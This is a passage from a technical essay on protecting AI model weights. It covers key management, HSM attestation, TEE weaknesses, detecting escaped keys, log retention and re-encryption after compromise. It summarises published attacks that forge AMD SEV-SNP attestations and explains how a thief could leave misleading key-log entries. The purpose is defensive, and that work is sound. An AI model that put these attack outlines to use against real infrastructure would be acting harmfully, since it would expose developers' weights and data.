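The danger depends heavily on who can reach the machine. *TEE Anchor* considers tightly guarded data centres more resistant because an attacker has to install the interposer by hand, though the developer still has to worry about staff with access to the racks. NVIDIA's design for customers' premises is meant to keep the weights from the customer, who may own both the building and the server. A developer that sends valuable weights to such a site is relying on a protection against physical attack that the processor makers decline to promise.

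### Attacks that need only software

A TEE is supposed to withstand an attacker who controls the host's software, and AMD's version has failed to do this too. In October 2025, researchers disclosed *RMPocalypse*, an attack that corrupts the table AMD processors use to track which virtual machine owns which memory. They used it to forge attestations and turn on debug mode in production virtual machines. SecurityWeek reports that the attack worked on AMD's Zen 3 to Zen 5 processors and that AMD sent patches to manufacturers.

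Fabricked, a 2026 attack, starts from the motherboard's firmware, which cloud providers control. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted, as Tom's Hardware notes. The researchers turned on debug mode after attestation, and the host could then decrypt the virtual machine's memory. A release policy that rejects machines in debug mode can't prevent this, because the machine was not in debug mode when the key service checked. AMD has released fixes, and a developer can require the fixed firmware before releasing a key.

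That remedy depends on the machine reporting its true firmware version. AMD tries to guarantee this with a separate attestation key for each version. In simplified form, each chip has a root secret, S, and firmware with version number v, from 0 to 255, receives S after the chip has hashed it 255 − v times. Firmware at version 8 can hash its value once more to get the value for version 7, but it can't get the value for version 9, because reversing a hash is impractical. A thief who breaks into old firmware therefore can't forge an attestation from newer firmware.

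In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted S itself from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the host's software and firmware but no physical access. With S, they could compute the secret for any version and forge a valid attestation for it, so requiring the latest firmware would not stop them.

AMD published a security brief about the first stage of the attack, which builds on a flaw the company disclosed in 2021. It said its internal expert saw no need to act on the second stage, because an attacker must first exploit the earlier flaw. That requirement doesn't prevent the attack, because the flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and Shen and Qin ran both stages in sequence. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a developer can avoid it by refusing to release keys to that generation.

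### A valid log entry for the wrong machine

Unlike a thief who has an escaped key-encryption key, a thief who forges an attestation still has to send the key service a request, which the service logs. But the log entry is misleading. It shows an authorised account and, where the service records it, the measurement of the approved program, even though the service encrypted the data key to a public key that the thief chose. The thief can then read the data key on a machine with no protection.

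The log is complete and unaltered, and every decryption still depends on a logged release. But an investigator who reads the entry will wrongly conclude that the key is inside a TEE. The thief can decrypt the weights any number of times without adding another entry.

Comparing the number of log entries with the number of recorded server starts, as in the earlier example, can reveal a thief who adds a machine. But if the thief forges the attestation of a server that was due to start anyway, the numbers match. A customer or data-centre employee with access to a legitimate server is in a good position to do this.

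A developer can make forgery harder by accepting attestations only from chips on a list of its own machines. Without the list, a thief could buy a server of the right type, extract its attestation key and use it to forge attestations for an unprotected machine. With the list, the thief has to attack one of the developer's own servers. The thief needs authorised credentials in either case, so it is still worthwhile to protect the serving accounts separately.

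### RAND's requirement, and the difficulty of meeting it

RAND's 2024 report avoids the dangers of an outside key service by requiring the TEE itself to generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, this requirement applies at the two highest of the report's five security levels. Those levels also require the TEE to include protection against physical attacks, and the code inside it to be specified in advance, audited and signed. For the highest level, RAND also recommends a team of experts who search for unknown flaws in the components that protect the weights, which would include the TEE.

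The requirement prevents a cloud administrator from granting themselves access by editing a policy in an outside service, and it leaves no backup for a thief to steal. But it also creates several engineering problems, starting with storage. Some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage and no confidential random source that would give the same key again after a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an enclave that never shuts down and keeps the key in its encrypted memory. If a power cut stops every enclave that holds the key, the key is lost, and so are the weights unless the developer has a second copy encrypted under an independent key.

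Running the model on many servers is also awkward. If fifty TEEs share one key, the first has to send it to the other 49, and should check an attestation from each one first. The first TEE is then releasing keys as the KMS did, and a forged attestation would work just as well against it. Each TEE could instead generate its own key and encrypt its own copy of the weights. For the two-terabyte model, this takes 100 terabytes of storage, which is affordable at $2,300 a month, using the earlier price of $23 per terabyte. But each TEE still has to receive the weights in a form it can read, and the sender needs an attestation for that too.

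Updates raise a similar problem. A new version of the program has a new measurement, so the old version needs a function that transfers the key to the new one, and anyone who can misuse that function can take the key.

The condition about physical attacks is the hardest to meet. Intel and AMD say that their server TEEs don't defend against physical attacks. A developer that moves its key from an HSM to such a TEE no longer has to trust whoever runs the key service, but loses the HSM's tamper protection. RAND wrote its requirement before the 2025 attacks, and ordinary server processors don't seem to meet it on their own. Guards, locked racks and tamper alarms can provide some of the missing protection in the developer's own data centre, though probably not on a customer's premises.

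Until the hardware improves, a developer that trusts the operator of its HSM is probably better off keeping the key-encryption key in the HSM. The developer can release only data keys, and only to listed machines that run an approved program with debugging off. A developer that mainly fears its cloud provider could run the HSM on its own premises, but it would then have to build and secure its own key service.

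## Finding out that a key has escaped and repairing the damage

A developer that trusts its key log assumes that no usable copy of the key exists outside the HSM. It cannot check this directly, but it can collect evidence that the hardware never released the key and watch for the traces people tend to leave when they copy a key or fetch the files it decrypts.

### Evidence that a key never left its device

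The two PKCS#11 history attributes, "always sensitive" and "never extractable", are some evidence that a key has stayed in hardware, but a software token can report them too. A key attestation is harder to fake because the HSM signs a statement about the key's origin and settings, and the signature traces back to the manufacturer. The PKI Consortium, an industry group concerned with digital certificates, gives software signing as a common use of attestation. Before a certificate authority vouches for a software publisher, it can check the attestation to confirm that the publisher's key is in approved hardware. Without an attestation, it might have to send the publisher a device or demand a formal audit.

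Microsoft has offered attestations to all customers of its Managed HSM since June 2025 (chenkaren, 2025, *General Availability*). According to Microsoft's *Validate Azure Key Vault Managed HSM keys with key attestation*, the customer downloads a file containing the key's properties, the signed statement and the certificates. A script then checks two chains of signatures and prints the key's attributes. One chain leads to Marvell, which makes the HSMs, and the other to Microsoft. Together they tie the key to genuine hardware that Microsoft operates.

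Many services do not offer attestation. The PKI Consortium lists it for Google's Cloud HSM, Azure Managed HSM, Entrust's nShield and Thales' Luna, but not for AWS KMS, AWS CloudHSM or the ordinary Azure Key Vault. CloudHSM's hardware is probably not the obstacle. The Consortium notes that it runs on Marvell devices, as Google's and Microsoft's services do, and Marvell's devices support attestation. A developer whose key is in AWS has to rely on Amazon's assurances and outside certifications.

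If the attestation confirms that the device generated the key and that both history attributes are true, no ordinary export command can have released the key. Nobody can turn the "extractable" setting back on, so an attestation from the day of creation also rules out later exports of this kind, provided the device follows its own rules.

An attestation can't show that the device is sound. An HSM with a fault that leaks keys would sign the same statement as one without. Six of the tokens in the Tookan tests returned sensitive keys on request, regardless of the keys' attributes. Someone who extracts a device's attestation key can also forge statements, as Shen and Qin did with AMD processors.

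Other copies can exist without contradicting the attestation:

- **Imported keys.** The device can vouch only for what has happened since the import. Under PKCS#11 an imported key fails both history attributes, so the import at least shows.
- **Clones and backups.** AWS's customers can copy a key to a second cluster with the "extractable" setting off. The attestation doesn't list such copies.
- **Keys for confidential machines.** Microsoft requires a key to be exportable before Azure can release it to a TEE, so no attestation can rule out copies of that key.
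- **Data keys.** They leave the HSM by design, and an attestation of the key-encryption key does not cover them.

An outside auditor also has difficulty confirming that an attested key is the one protecting the weights. For a signing key, the auditor can compare the public key in the attestation with the one that recipients use. A symmetric key-encryption key has no public half, so the developer could present a valid attestation for one key while protecting the weights with another. To rule this out, the auditor would have to watch the attested key unwrap a real data key and then watch that data key decrypt a weight file.

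### Recommendations written for signing keys

After the 2023 theft, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked the major US cloud providers how they protect their login systems. It then recommended a set of practices that were each already in use by at least one provider. These practices suit signing keys, because a forged token has to pass through a service that can check it. A developer would benefit much less from applying them to its model weights.

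Google, for example, gives each credential a unique identifier where possible and records it in a database when the credential is issued. Google can then look up any credential someone presents, and a forged one will have no record. The Board notes that this doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. It is even less useful for stolen weights, because the thief decrypts them on their own computer and has no reason to check the developer's database.

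The Board also recommends hidden markers, such as the proprietary data that Microsoft now puts in its tokens. The nearest equivalent for weights is to make tiny, harmless changes to the numbers, different in each copy. If a stolen model turned up for sale, the developer could tell which copy it came from. This would not help if the thief ran the model privately, because the developer would have nothing to examine.

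Limiting each key to as little as possible also works well for model weights. Oracle's cloud requires a separate key pair for each customer, and AWS gives each user or role its own keys. A developer can likewise use a separate key-encryption key for each model, so that an escaped key exposes only that model.

Automatic rotation works less well for encryption keys than for signing keys. The Board suggests replacing keys frequently, for example monthly, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend validity periods that depend on how a signing key is used, such as whether it serves more than one customer. NIST published the final version in September 2026, according to NIST's *News & Updates*. Both measures work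 because recipients stop accepting the stolen key. A retired encryption key, however, still decrypts everything encrypted under it, so monthly rotation protects models encrypted after the key is replaced but not those already in storage.

The Board's advice to keep keys in isolated systems and release them as little as possible applies to weights without adaptation.

### Signs that a key has escaped

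Because no recipient can catch the misuse, the developer has to look for copying of the key or the weights. The best time to catch a key is while it is being copied out. Microsoft advises Azure Key Vault customers to watch the log for KeyBackup and KeyRestore operations and to set alerts for unexpected activity.

A stolen Azure backup is less useful to a thief than a plain copy of the key. According to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault backup and restore*, nobody can decrypt the backup outside Azure, and it can be restored only to a vault in the same subscription and geographic area. The thief therefore needs access to the customer's subscription. Once restored, though, the copy is independent of the original, and the second vault has its own permissions and log, so alerts have to cover every vault in the subscription, including new ones.

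Microsoft also recommends monitoring KeyRelease, the operation that sends a key to a confidential machine. Servers need it to start, so releases are routine, and alerts for every one would soon be too frequent to be useful. The company therefore suggests looking for unfamiliar accounts or network addresses and sudden increases in volume.

#### Searching for one's own keys

A developer that didn't notice a key being copied can still search for the copy. It can search for data keys using stored hashes, as described earlier for crash dumps. This doesn't work for a key-encryption key, because the HSM has never revealed the key for the developer to hash. Instead, the HSM can encrypt a short test message once, and a scanner can try to decrypt it using every 32-byte stretch of every file as the key. If one works, the scanner has found the key.

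This takes more computing than comparing hashes, but is still practical. A petabyte of file shares, mailboxes and backups contains about 10^15 possible starting positions. At an assumed four million attempts per second on each processor core, a thousand cores would finish in just under three days. The scanner also has to unpack compressed files and decode keys that someone saved as text. It can't open encrypted archives or password vaults, which is where a careful administrator would put a key. A service with an unpublished ciphertext format, such as AWS's KMS, would not supply a usable test message.

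Finding the key in readable form on the developer's own systems proves that it has escaped and shows the developer where to start. A search that finds nothing shows only that those systems hold no readable copy, because the search can't cover a thief's systems.

#### Decoys

A decoy key left where a thief might look can reveal a theft only if using it leaves a record that the developer can see. If the decoy only decrypts a file, the thief can try it on a private machine without the developer finding out, just as with the real key.

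The developer can create a decoy key in the HSM, make it exportable and give it a tempting name, such as that of the production model. No legitimate program uses this key, so an alarm triggered by any attempt to wrap it would have practically no false positives. A file labelled as a key backup can serve the same purpose if the storage system reports every time someone opens it. The developer could also encrypt a worthless model under the decoy key and include a login credential among its files. Anyone who used the credential would have to contact the developer's systems, where the attempt could be detected. Some intruders will recognise a decoy or never come across it, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that no key has escaped.

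#### Reads of the encrypted weights

A thief also needs the weight files, and fetching them usually involves the storage service. Comparing the storage log with the key log then reveals the use of a copied key. In the earlier example, fifty servers each read 200 files and send the KMS 200 requests to unwrap data keys, so each log should show 10,000 entries. A thief with a copy of the key-encryption key can download the 200 files and decrypt them without contacting the KMS. The storage log then shows 10,200 reads, while the key log still shows 10,000 unwrapping requests.

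The developer would compare the two logs account by account. Replication, backups and integrity checks also read encrypted files without decrypting them, so these jobs need their own accounts. One download of a large file may produce several log entries, so it's better to count distinct files than entries. A thief can still defeat the comparison by taking the files from somewhere other than the storage service, such as a server's local disk or an old backup.

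Records of outbound traffic offer another chance to detect a theft, because two terabytes of weights have to leave the building. The records show only that a lot of data went out, but a large transfer from a machine that has no reason to make one is worth investigating, even when the key logs show nothing suspicious.

### How long to keep the records

All of these signals depend on old logs. Microsoft couldn't determine when its signing key was stolen, and in response the Board advised providers to log all access to their most important keys and the systems that hold them, and to analyse the logs continuously. It also advised keeping the logs for as long as a key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires. It thinks at least ten years may be appropriate for some especially valuable logs.

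Keeping logs for two years after a key expires is reasonable for a signing key, since nobody should still accept its signatures, but it is a bare minimum for a key that protects weights. If a copy of an old key turns up in a forgotten backup five years later, the developer will want to know who read the files it decrypts, and those files may be much older than the copy. The developer should keep the logs for as long as the model would be worth stealing.

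The logs are small enough that storage costs don't justify discarding them. The example model produces about 520,000 key-log entries a year, or roughly one gigabyte at an assumed two kilobytes each. The storage log may be several times larger, but it would still be far smaller than the weights.

### What to do first

When a developer discovers that a key may have escaped, Microsoft recommends containing the breach, creating a new key in a clean vault, moving all dependent services to it, and only then disabling the old key. Disabling or deleting the original has no effect on a restored copy, and doing so before the move cuts off every service that depends on the key.

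Blocking requests does stop an intruder who has stolen permission to use the key rather than a copy of the key. The developer often won't know at first which was stolen, but it can withdraw the suspicious account's permission at once and keep the key working for the servers until its replacement is ready.

The NIST guidance is similar in principle. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, require the owner of a compromised key to revoke it and stop encrypting with it, but allow the owner to keep decrypting existing data with it under controlled conditions. They also describe a suspended state for a key that is only suspected of being compromised, so that the owner can investigate before starting a burdensome replacement. Their text is a draft revision, and as of December 2025, NIST's *Key Management* still listed the previous revision as the current version.

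In the draft, Barker and Barker list the types of key that an owner must destroy as soon as it suspects a compromise. The list includes symmetric keys that wrap other keys for storage, such as a key-encryption key for weights. If a developer destroyed that key before re-wrapping the data keys, it could lose every model the key protects. The instruction also conflicts with the draft's general rule about continued decryption, so it may be a mistake. Until NIST resolves the conflict, a developer should follow the general rule.

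Damage assessment should begin immediately, and Barker and Barker warn that it can be very complex. They say the compromise of a key that protects many other stored keys is among the hardest to recover from. Their recovery plan specifies whom to notify, who will do the recovery work and how to obtain new keys, and it includes an inventory of all existing keys. The inventory is probably the most valuable part for a model developer, because without it nobody can tell which models, checkpoints and backups the escaped key opens.

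Barker and Barker also point out that a thief can use a stolen key to encrypt false information. Someone with a data key and access to the storage system could replace a weight file with an altered version, which would still pass the integrity check in AES-GCM. The developer should therefore compare the decrypted weights with checksums kept elsewhere before encrypting them again.

### Rotation, re-wrapping and re-encryption

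"Rotating a key" can refer to different repairs. Rotating the key-encryption key creates a new version for future use, but key services usually keep the old version so that existing data keys still work. The wrapped data keys in storage don't change, so a thief with the old key can still unwrap them.

In re-wrapping, the developer also unwraps each data key with the old key-encryption key and wraps it again under the new one. For the example model, this means processing 200 keys, or 6,400 bytes, which should take seconds. The weight files and the data keys themselves do not change.

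To re-encrypt the weights, the developer decrypts the files and encrypts them under new data keys. At one gigabyte per second, the two-terabyte model takes about 33 minutes. A thousand checkpoints of the same size would take about 23 days on one machine, or a little over two days on ten.

The table shows which thief each repair stops. The last two columns assume the developer also deletes the old wrapped keys or the old weight files, including backup copies.

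| What the thief has so far | Rotation alone | Rotation and re-wrapping | Re-encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key-encryption key only | No | Yes | Yes |
| The data keys, but not the weight files | No | No | Yes |
| The weight files and wrapped data keys, but no key to unwrap them | No | In part | Yes, once the old keys are gone |
| The weight files and the keys to open them | No | No | No |

Rotation alone stops none of these thieves, although it protects models that the developer encrypts later. Re-wrapping is enough only if the developer is confident that the thief never reached the wrapped data keys. Developers will rarely be confident of this, because the wrapped keys often sit next to the weight files under fairly weak protection. For a single important model, the developer should re-encrypt, since this takes only half an hour of computing.

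The third row describes someone who has collected ciphertext and is waiting for a key to leak. Re-wrapping helps a little, because the stolen wrapped keys become useless once the developer destroys the old key-encryption key. But the same data keys remain in use, and one could still leak from a server. After re-encryption, the developer can destroy the old data keys too, which makes the stolen files permanently unreadable.

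Azure can keep a deleted key recoverable for 7 to 90 days, and Microsoft recommends a setting that prevents anyone from removing it sooner. The delay protects against mistakes and sabotage, but it also gives an intruder with administrator rights time to restore the old key, so the developer should keep its alerts on that key until it is permanently deleted.

Nothing in the table helps against the last thief, because ciphertext that someone has already copied stays readable forever to anyone with the old key. With a signing key, by contrast, the owner can stop future forgeries by telling recipients to reject the key. If the developer can't rule out that someone has both the copied ciphertext and the old key, it has to plan as if someone else has the model.

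Mass re-encryption also carries some risk. A thousand checkpoints with 200 data keys each produce 200,000 unwrapping requests in a few days, and an intruder's requests would be hard to pick out among them. The machines doing the work hold one model after another in readable form. A developer with many old checkpoints could reduce both problems by first deleting the ones it no longer needs.

### The period in which the log proves nothing

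The following example uses invented dates to show what a developer can and can't establish after an escape.

- **6 January 2025:** The developer creates a key-encryption key in an HSM and encrypts model A under it.
- **10 March 2025:** An administrator exports the key and saves a usable copy in a password vault.
- **1 August 2025:** The developer starts to log reads of its stored files.
- **1 October 2025:** It encrypts model B under the same key-encryption key.
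- **2 February 2026:** Someone discovers the copy in the vault.
- **9 February 2026:** The developer finishes re-encrypting both models under new keys and deletes the old files.

Until 10 March 2025, the key log is good evidence of when the weights were decrypted, because the key could be used only inside the HSM. From that day on, a clean log can't rule out decryptions by someone who might have the copied key. This gap lasts 336 days, until the developer deletes the last of the old files. The logging guarantee holds again for the new files, which are encrypted under new keys.

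The gap in the key log has a clear end only for thieves who had not yet taken the files. Anyone who had obtained both the files and the key by 9 February 2026 can decrypt the old version of the model at any later time.

The storage log can help show whether anyone stole model B's files. The developer was already logging reads when those files were created on 1 October 2025. If it can account for every read up to 9 February, and nobody could have taken the files another way, model B is probably safe even though the key escaped, because a thief would have no files to decrypt with it.

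Model A is harder to investigate. The copy of its key did not exist before 10 March 2025, but a thief could have downloaded the files in January and obtained the key months later. The developer therefore needs read records from 6 January, and it has none until 1 August, so the investigation cannot rule out a download during those 207 days.

If the developer had kept storage logs for only 90 days, its records on 2 February 2026 would have started at 4 November 2025. It could not have accounted for model B's first month, and both models would have been in doubt.

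The developer in this example has the advantage of knowing when the administrator made the copy. If it had instead found the key on a thief's computer, with no indication of how it got there, the gap would begin on the day the developer created the key. Microsoft was in roughly that position in 2023, with a key it had created in 2016.

### Limiting the damage beforehand

Barker and Barker write that the worst kind of compromise is one that nobody detects, and that designers should minimize what a single compromised key exposes. For model weights, limiting that exposure is probably a better use of effort than any detection method, since so many key escapes would leave no trace.

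#### A separate key for each copy

A developer that serves a model from five regions can encrypt each region's copy under different data keys. How much this helps depends on how a thief might get in. Suppose each region has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking its data keys and an independent 5 percent chance of leaking its weight files. If all regions share the same data keys, a thief can combine keys from any region with files from any region, and the chance that the model is stolen in a given year is about 1.1 percent. With separate keys, the thief needs both from the same region, and the chance falls to about 0.25 percent.

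This calculation assumes that the two kinds of leak are independent. An intruder who takes over a whole region may well get both at once, and then separate keys don't protect the model, because every copy contains all of it. Separate keys still make the investigation easier, because a key found in the wrong place identifies the region it came from, and the developer has to examine only that region's logs.

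#### A key service that is usually offline

The offline KMS that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for particularly risky models gives an intruder much less opportunity. If the example's fifty servers all reload in the same two-hour window each week, an intruder with stolen credentials can reach the KMS about 1 percent of the time. The intruder also can't send an export command to the HSM while it is disconnected.

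The arrangement is awkward for a busy service because a server that crashes between windows can't reload the model until the next one, unless someone makes an exception, and frequent exceptions would defeat the purpose. Within the window, the intruder's requests are mixed with 10,000 legitimate ones. While the KMS is disconnected, it can't log failed attempts to reach it, so the developer needs to record those at the network's edge.

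An offline service suits models that nobody is serving, such as an unreleased model or an old checkpoint that researchers open twice a year. Each connection is then planned and tied to a named person, and the log is short enough for someone to read. Keeping the service offline does not stop a thief who already has a copy of the key.

#### Keys that no single machine holds

Custodians who split a key still have to reassemble it on some machine before they can use it. With threshold decryption, each machine instead performs part of the calculation with its own share, and combining the results unwraps the data key without reassembling the key-encryption key.

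In a small example that uses remainders after division by 23, the secret key is 9, and two machines hold the shares 4 and 5. A wrapped data key comes with the number 10, and unwrapping it requires the remainder of 10^9, which is 20. The first machine computes 10^4, which leaves 18, and the second computes 10^5, which leaves 19. Multiplying 18 by 19 gives 342, which also leaves 20. Neither machine has seen the other's share or the secret key. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

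Standards for such methods are still being developed. NIST held preview talks in September and October 2026 for schemes that outside researchers plan to submit. A large quantum computer could also break encryption that uses the kind of arithmetic in the example, which is a concern for ciphertext that a thief can store for decades.

Ordinary HSMs can achieve much of the same effect. The developer wraps each data key under a key in one HSM, then wraps the result under a key in a second HSM, so a server needs both HSMs to unwrap the data key. A thief with a copy of one wrapping key still has to send a request to the other HSM, which logs it. The logging guarantee then fails only if both wrapping keys escape. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping in a given year, the chance that both escape that year is 0.01 percent.

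Double wrapping increases the risk of losing access to the weights. They become unreadable if either HSM loses its key, so if each key has a 1 percent chance of loss, the combined chance is about 2 percent. Keeping a second copy of the weights under an independent key reduces this risk. A developer could double-wrap the copy that its servers use every week and keep a separately encrypted copy for emergencies. A single escaped key could open the emergency copy if it were wrapped only once, so that copy needs double wrapping too if the developer can afford two more HSMs.

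Double wrapping does not protect the data keys after they reach a server, but the developer can limit how many keys each server receives by dividing the model. If two servers each run half of it, each needs only 100 of the 200 data keys, and a crash dump from one exposes half the weights. With eight servers, a dump from one would expose an eighth. Large models already run on several machines, so the developer mainly has to make sure that each server's permission covers only its own files.
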